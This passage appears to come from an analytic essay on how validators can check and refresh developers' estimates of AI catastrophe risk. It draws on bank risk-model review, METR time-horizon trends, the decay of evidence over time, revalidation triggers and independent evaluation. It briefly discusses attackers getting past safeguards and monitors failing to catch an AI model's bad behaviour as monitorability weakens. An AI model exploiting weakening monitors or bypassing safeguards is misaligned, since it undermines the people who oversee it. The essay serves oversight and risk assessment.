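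Researchers could detect the banks' bias because many loans default, several banks judge the same borrower, and trading losses are frequent enough to count. A validator of a single catastrophe estimate has no such data, but can still check whether the developer acts on a higher risk than it reports, as the banks did when they charged higher interest rates. If the developer reports a risk of 1 in 1,000 to a regulator while its own security team plans for 1 in 200, the validator should ask why.

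### A yearly review when AI changes within months

Even an honest estimate goes out of date. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve expected banks to review each risk model at least once a year. It now lets the timing depend on factors such as how often the model changes and what data are available.

AI capabilities can change a great deal in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews.

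The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which implies that horizons grow between 8 and 13 times a year. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A validator can therefore be fairly confident that last year's estimate is out of date, but less confident that an AI model can now do a particular 40-hour task.

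These tasks mostly involve software. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An attack on a real target may be more like that messier work than like a benchmark.

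Even where the horizon does grow tenfold, the risk need not. Suppose one step of an attack would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the odds that an AI model completes it equal the model's horizon divided by 100 hours. With a horizon of 100 hours, the odds are even, as the definition requires. If the horizon grows tenfold each year, the chances change like this:

| Horizon | Chance of completing one 100-hour step | Chance of completing three such steps |
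|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9% | 0.08% |
| 100 hours, a year later | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 hours, two years later | 91% | 75% |
| 10,000 hours, three years later | 99% | 97% |

In the first year, the chance of completing one step rises about fivefold, but the chance of completing all three rises about 170-fold. By the third year, both are close to 100 per cent, so they have almost stopped rising. Risk can therefore grow much faster than capability for a while and then much more slowly.

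The other terms in the developer's formula may not change. A longer horizon doesn't by itself create more people who want to cause mass harm, and defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair weaknesses. If the share of attempts carried out after getting past the safeguards rose from 5 to 15 per cent and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of catastrophe would triple to about 1 in 330. If attempts also tripled and the chance of passing the SB 53 threshold doubled, it would be about 1 in 56. METR's trend is therefore a good reason to repeat the estimate rather than multiply the old one by the growth in horizon.

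### How much is last year's evidence worth?

An old clean record also becomes less informative as AI changes. One simple way to represent this is to give evidence a half-life. If evidence loses half its weight every 3.6 months, a model-year from a year ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one.

Suppose five developers each add one model-year a year, without a catastrophe. New evidence arrives at a steady rate while old evidence fades, so the total settles at

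effective model-years = model-years added per year × half-life in years / ln 2

which is 5 × 0.3 / 0.693, or about 2.2. The table shows what this does to the upper bound on the yearly chance of catastrophe after four years, when the five developers have 20 model-years between them:

| Half-life of the evidence | Effective model-years | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence never ages | 20 | 14% |
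| 3 years | 13 | 21% |
| 1 year | 6.8 | 36% |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 75% |

With the shortest half-life, waiting longer does not help, because the five developers would still have 2.2 effective model-years after 40 years. The pool would need about 6,900 developers to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 from clean records alone.

The 3.6-month half-life is an illustrative assumption copied from METR's doubling time. Nobody has shown that evidence about catastrophes ages at the same rate as capabilities grow, and different kinds of evidence probably age at different rates. A drill that measured how quickly banks restore payments may be informative for years, while a test of safeguards may lose most of its value when someone publishes a new way to bypass them. Evidence that a defence failed may also stay informative longer than evidence that it held. If an AI model could break into a company's network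 last year, a stronger one can probably do so now unless someone has fixed the weakness, but a failed attempt last year is much weaker evidence about what a stronger model can do.

### Expiry dates and triggers

A developer can use the same calculation to put an expiry date on a test. In the earlier example, none of 200 attempts got past the safeguards, and the upper bound was 1.5 per cent. With a half-life of 3.6 months, the test counts as only about 28 attempts after ten months. The bound then reaches 10 per cent, the rate in the developer's estimate, and from that point the test no longer supports the estimate. Doubling the number of attempts would postpone the expiry date by only 3.6 months, so the developer would do better to test regularly than to run one large test.

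A date alone isn't enough, because a new AI model may arrive the week after a review, so the developer could add both a trigger and an expiry date to its log of assumptions:

| Assumption | Event that triggers revalidation | Illustrative expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Ten serious attempts a year | Another developer tightens its safeguards or withdraws an AI model | 6 months |
| 10% of attempts get past the safeguards | A new version, a new tool or a published trick | 10 months |
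| 5% of those are carried out | An AI model completes a step that previously needed an expert | 4 months |
| 2% of completed attacks pass the SB 53 threshold | A drill or a real attack shows slower recovery than expected | 12 months |

The expiry date also protects against gradual change. Twenty small upgrades could together double the AI model's ability to help an attacker, even if no single one is large enough to trigger a review.

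Someone also has to notice the trigger, and no single organisation has all the relevant information, which includes reports on criminal groups, incident databases and logs of how customers use an AI model. Even the developer may find some changes hard to see. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A screening program that nobody has changed could therefore start to miss more bad behaviour.

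Frequent revalidation also requires enough experts. If five developers each release six new versions a year, and each version takes a team six weeks to review, the reviews add up to 180 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy about four teams. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that the field already lacks the resources to keep up. A regulator could limit the work by rechecking only the inputs that a trigger affects, or by treating an expired estimate as no estimate, so that a developer that wants to rely on it must pay for the review.

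### Worst cases for what attackers choose

Some estimates would need less frequent revision if the developer assumed that attackers would find the weakest route. In the example of the ten routes, it could use that route's 55 per cent attack success rate instead of the 10 per cent average. The estimate would then stay the same when attackers discovered the route.

Assuming the worst case for every input would make the estimate too high to be useful. It is more practical to assume it only for what an attacker can choose, such as the route, the timing and which company's AI model to use. An average is reasonable for quantities that no single attacker controls, such as how many people want to cause mass harm.

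Even this rule can overstate the risk. If only half of the attackers knew about the weakest route and the rest chose at random, the success rate would be about 33 per cent, not 55. The rule can also understate the risk if testers haven't found the weakest route, so a worst-case assumption needs an expiry date too.

### Estimates from people without a stake

The bias in banks' figures is a reason for outsiders to make their own estimates as well as check the developer's. This is difficult because a developer often controls what outsiders can see and publish.

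METR's work at Anthropic shows two versions of the problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot fully check the basis for those conclusions.

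Access can also depend on the developer's consent. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Laws that require independent audits could make outside review depend less on developers' decisions.

Even an evaluator that is independent of the developer can have incentives to skew its findings. It may soften a report to keep its access, or stress the danger because alarming findings attract attention and funding. Jackson and colleagues describe a related weakness in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many research groups. The panel needs consensus, so governments that prefer cautious findings can put pressure on it, and its reports have historically understated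 the pace of climate change.

The developer and an outside panel could check for bias on either side by copying the comparison that Plosser and Santos made between banks in the same syndicate. Each would estimate the risk from the same AI models without seeing the other's figures. If neither tended to give lower figures, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that the developer's were lower for all of eight models. Such a result would be strong evidence of a consistent difference, and getting it wouldn't require waiting for a catastrophe. It would not show whether the developer was too optimistic or the panel too pessimistic.
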